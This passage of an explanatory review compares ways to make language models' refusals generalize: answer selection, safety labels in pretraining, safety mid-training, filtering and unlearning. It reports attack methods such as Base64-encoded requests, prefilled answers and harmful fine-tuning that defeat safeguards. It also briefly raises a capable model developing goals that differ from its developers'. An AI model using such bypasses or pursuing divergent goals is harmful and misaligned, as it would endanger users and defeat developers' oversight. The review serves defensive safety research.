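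Here h_new and h_old are the student's activations after and before training, and the similarity is 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers chose the answer with the lowest similarity out of eight. This reduced the attack success rate on three safety tests by a relative 28% to 35%, but it also lowered scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test. The method still helped after reinforcement learning, so that stage had not removed the old habits either.

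*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* describes a similar pattern in models with ordinary refusal training. Choosing the best of several answers to an unfamiliar attack made the models considerably safer. The paper takes this as a sign that they had enough safety knowledge but did not use it consistently. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because choosing the safest answer would make even an unreliable model look safe. If a model refuses only 30% of the time and its answers are independent, at least one of eight answers will be a refusal 94% of the time.

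*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that models generalize better when they learn from varied cases than when they rely on a fixed list of rules, and that they also refuse fewer harmless requests. Cases give the model practice in recognizing where a principle applies, which a list of rules may not show.

### Teaching safety during pretraining

Developers usually add safety training after a model has acquired most of its abilities, and with far less data. If they taught safety during pretraining, it would be covered in the same wide range of text from which the model learns everything else.

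Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, inserted short safety judgments into pretraining text. They divided each document into passages of roughly 100 words. After each passage, they added a label from a small classifier, marking the passage as safe or identifying the kind of harm it contained. Unsafe labels also came with an end-of-text marker, so the model learned to stop after producing something harmful. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on answers with similar labels.

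The model that saw the labels in both pretraining and fine-tuning recognized 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for a model that saw them only in fine-tuning. Slightly more of the first model's alarms were false, but it was less likely to stop making safety judgments under attack.

The advantage of including safety labels in pretraining may shrink as models grow. Across models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, the version with labels in pretraining always classified safety better, but the version with labels only in fine-tuning improved quickly with size. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from limited safety data, as Howe and colleagues also suspected. The labels are also limited by the classifier that produced them, which had only 0.6 billion parameters. If it could not decode a passage in Base64, the model would learn nothing useful about harm in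 Base64 from its label.

### Adding a safety stage before fine-tuning

Developers can teach safety during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model still learns by predicting text, usually from a smaller and more carefully chosen collection. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this stage in *Safety Mid-Training* to teach safety and ordinary reasoning together.

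They started with 185,000 prompts, some harmful and some not. For each one, the model wrote a document covering the goal, relevant knowledge, constraints and possible consequences, then reasoned its way to an answer. In the document for a mathematics problem, the model described how to solve it. For an attempt to steal a password, the model identified the harm and suggested legitimate account recovery instead. A judge model removed poor examples, leaving about 200 million tokens.

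Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on either a balanced mixture of safety and general examples or general examples alone. The table shows average attack success rates on seven safety tests.

| Model | Balanced fine-tuning | General examples only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no safety mid-training | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, safety mid-training | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, no safety mid-training | 12.6% | 11.6% |
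| Qwen3-8B, safety mid-training | 3.4% | 5.1% |

Safety mid-training remained effective after later training that contained no safety examples. Reinforcement learning on general tasks lowered Qwen3-4B's safety score by only 1.4 points with safety mid-training, compared with 13.2 points without it.

The reasoning examples worked better for mid-training than for fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B directly on them, the attack success rate was 22.8%, the same as with their standard fine-tuning data. When they used the same examples for mid-training, it fell to 7.5%. Training on harmful prompts alone brought the attack success rate to zero, but the model refused far more harmless requests and became less useful. A mixture with 25% harmful prompts worked best.

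These results come from public safety tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They are good evidence that safety taught before fine-tuning lasts longer. They are weaker evidence about mismatched generalization, because the researchers did not separate familiar forms of request from forms missing from the safety data.

### Teaching the reasons

Explaining why a rule exists might help a model apply it in situations that its training examples don't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Jon Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic describe experiments on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

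Anthropic has also tested "model spec midtraining", in which a model is trained, before fine-tuning, on documents that explain its intended values and the reasons for them. In one experiment, these documents changed how two models generalised from identical fine-tuning on which cheeses to prefer. One model's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

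Experience with larger systems is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments, which show that some training generalizes further than other training, but it means developers can't assume that training will generalize just because it came early or included reasons.

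### Removing the ability

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data instead of improving refusal. The model may still read Base64 and fail to refuse harmful requests written in it, but it won't have the knowledge to answer them. The same filter protects against every other way of disguising a request.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on such text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Filtering is therefore especially valuable for open models, which people can retrain and run without a guard.

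However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Even if the bookshop's chatbot has never seen the last chapter, a customer who has the book can paste the chapter in and ask for a summary. That customer gains little, since he already has the chapter. But an agent that can search the web may find and explain documents that its user could not have found or understood alone.

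A model may also work out what the filter removed. Li and colleagues tested this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. The model could learn that a particular drug causes heart failure, as a doctor might need to know, but it was supposed to refuse when asked which drug would cause it. They trained small models with 135 million parameters on different versions of the data, then attacked them by supplying the start of an answer or by fine-tuning them on harmless examples.

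| Treatment of the pretraining data | Success when the attacker starts the answer | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful answers rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Every mention of a harmful effect removed | near zero | near zero |
| Harmful answers removed and safety labels added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing only the harmful answers was not enough, because the model could reverse the facts about side effects. Removing those facts as well stopped the attacks, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. With the safety labels, accuracy was 75.0%.

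Making a real weapon usually takes many more steps than reversing one fact, so the experiment probably overstates how easily a small model can recover what a filter removed. But it shows why dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and legitimate uses, is hard to filter. A lenient filter leaves material from which a capable model can infer what was removed, and making the filter stricter also removes useful medicine or biology.

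The safety labels did not solve the problem for open models either. In the experiments with 1.7-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues assumed that a company controlled the fine-tuning and could mix in a few safety examples and make the model begin each answer with a safety judgment. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, 7% of attacks succeeded with those controls and 79.5% without them.

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model by changing its parameters until it scores badly on tests of a chosen subject. This takes much less compute than pretraining a new model, but a low score may mean either that the model has lost the knowledge or that it has only stopped expressing it. Researchers can check by training the model on a small amount of related text. If its score recovers much faster than that of a model that never had the knowledge, the unlearning was incomplete.

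### Which approaches keep pace

| Approach | What improves with the model | What developers must still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activity | Understanding of new forms of request | A new probe for each model, and examples of what counts as harmful |
| Reasoning about rules | Decoding requests and applying rules to them | Clear rules, and training to use them |
| Safety in pretraining or mid-training | Possibly how much the model learns from each example | New training data for new kinds of harm |
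| Filtering or unlearning | Nothing | A wider filter as models get better at inferring what is missing |

Suppose the bookshop's next chatbot can read mirror writing, which none of the shop's safety data includes. The shop has to train a new probe, because the old one was trained on the old chatbot's internal activity, but it can reuse the same English examples. If the new chatbot represents a request for the murderer's name in much the same way in either script, the probe will catch both. A chatbot that reasons about rules can decode the message and apply the rule it already knows. Safety taught in pretraining may carry over, but the shop would have to test it. Filtering the last chapters out of the training data works equally well for both scripts, but it would fail if the new chatbot could solve the mystery from the earlier chapters.

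Probes and reasoning therefore come closest to matching the model's ability to read requests, but neither automatically recognizes new kinds of harm. If a new model can help with a harm that nobody had thought to forbid, the probe has no training examples of it and the reasoning has no rule to apply. Filtering works regardless of the form of the request, but it gets weaker as the model gets better at research and inference.

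None of these experiments kept a safeguard's training data fixed while the protected model improved over several generations, so the comparison is partly inferred from how the methods work. Guan and colleagues were optimistic about o1 because its better reasoning also made it better at following safety rules. They warned that the trend might not last, since a more capable model could develop goals that differ from its developers'. Reasoning about rules protects people only if the model follows them. A probe can work even when the model doesn't refuse, as long as the model's internal activity shows what it is doing.
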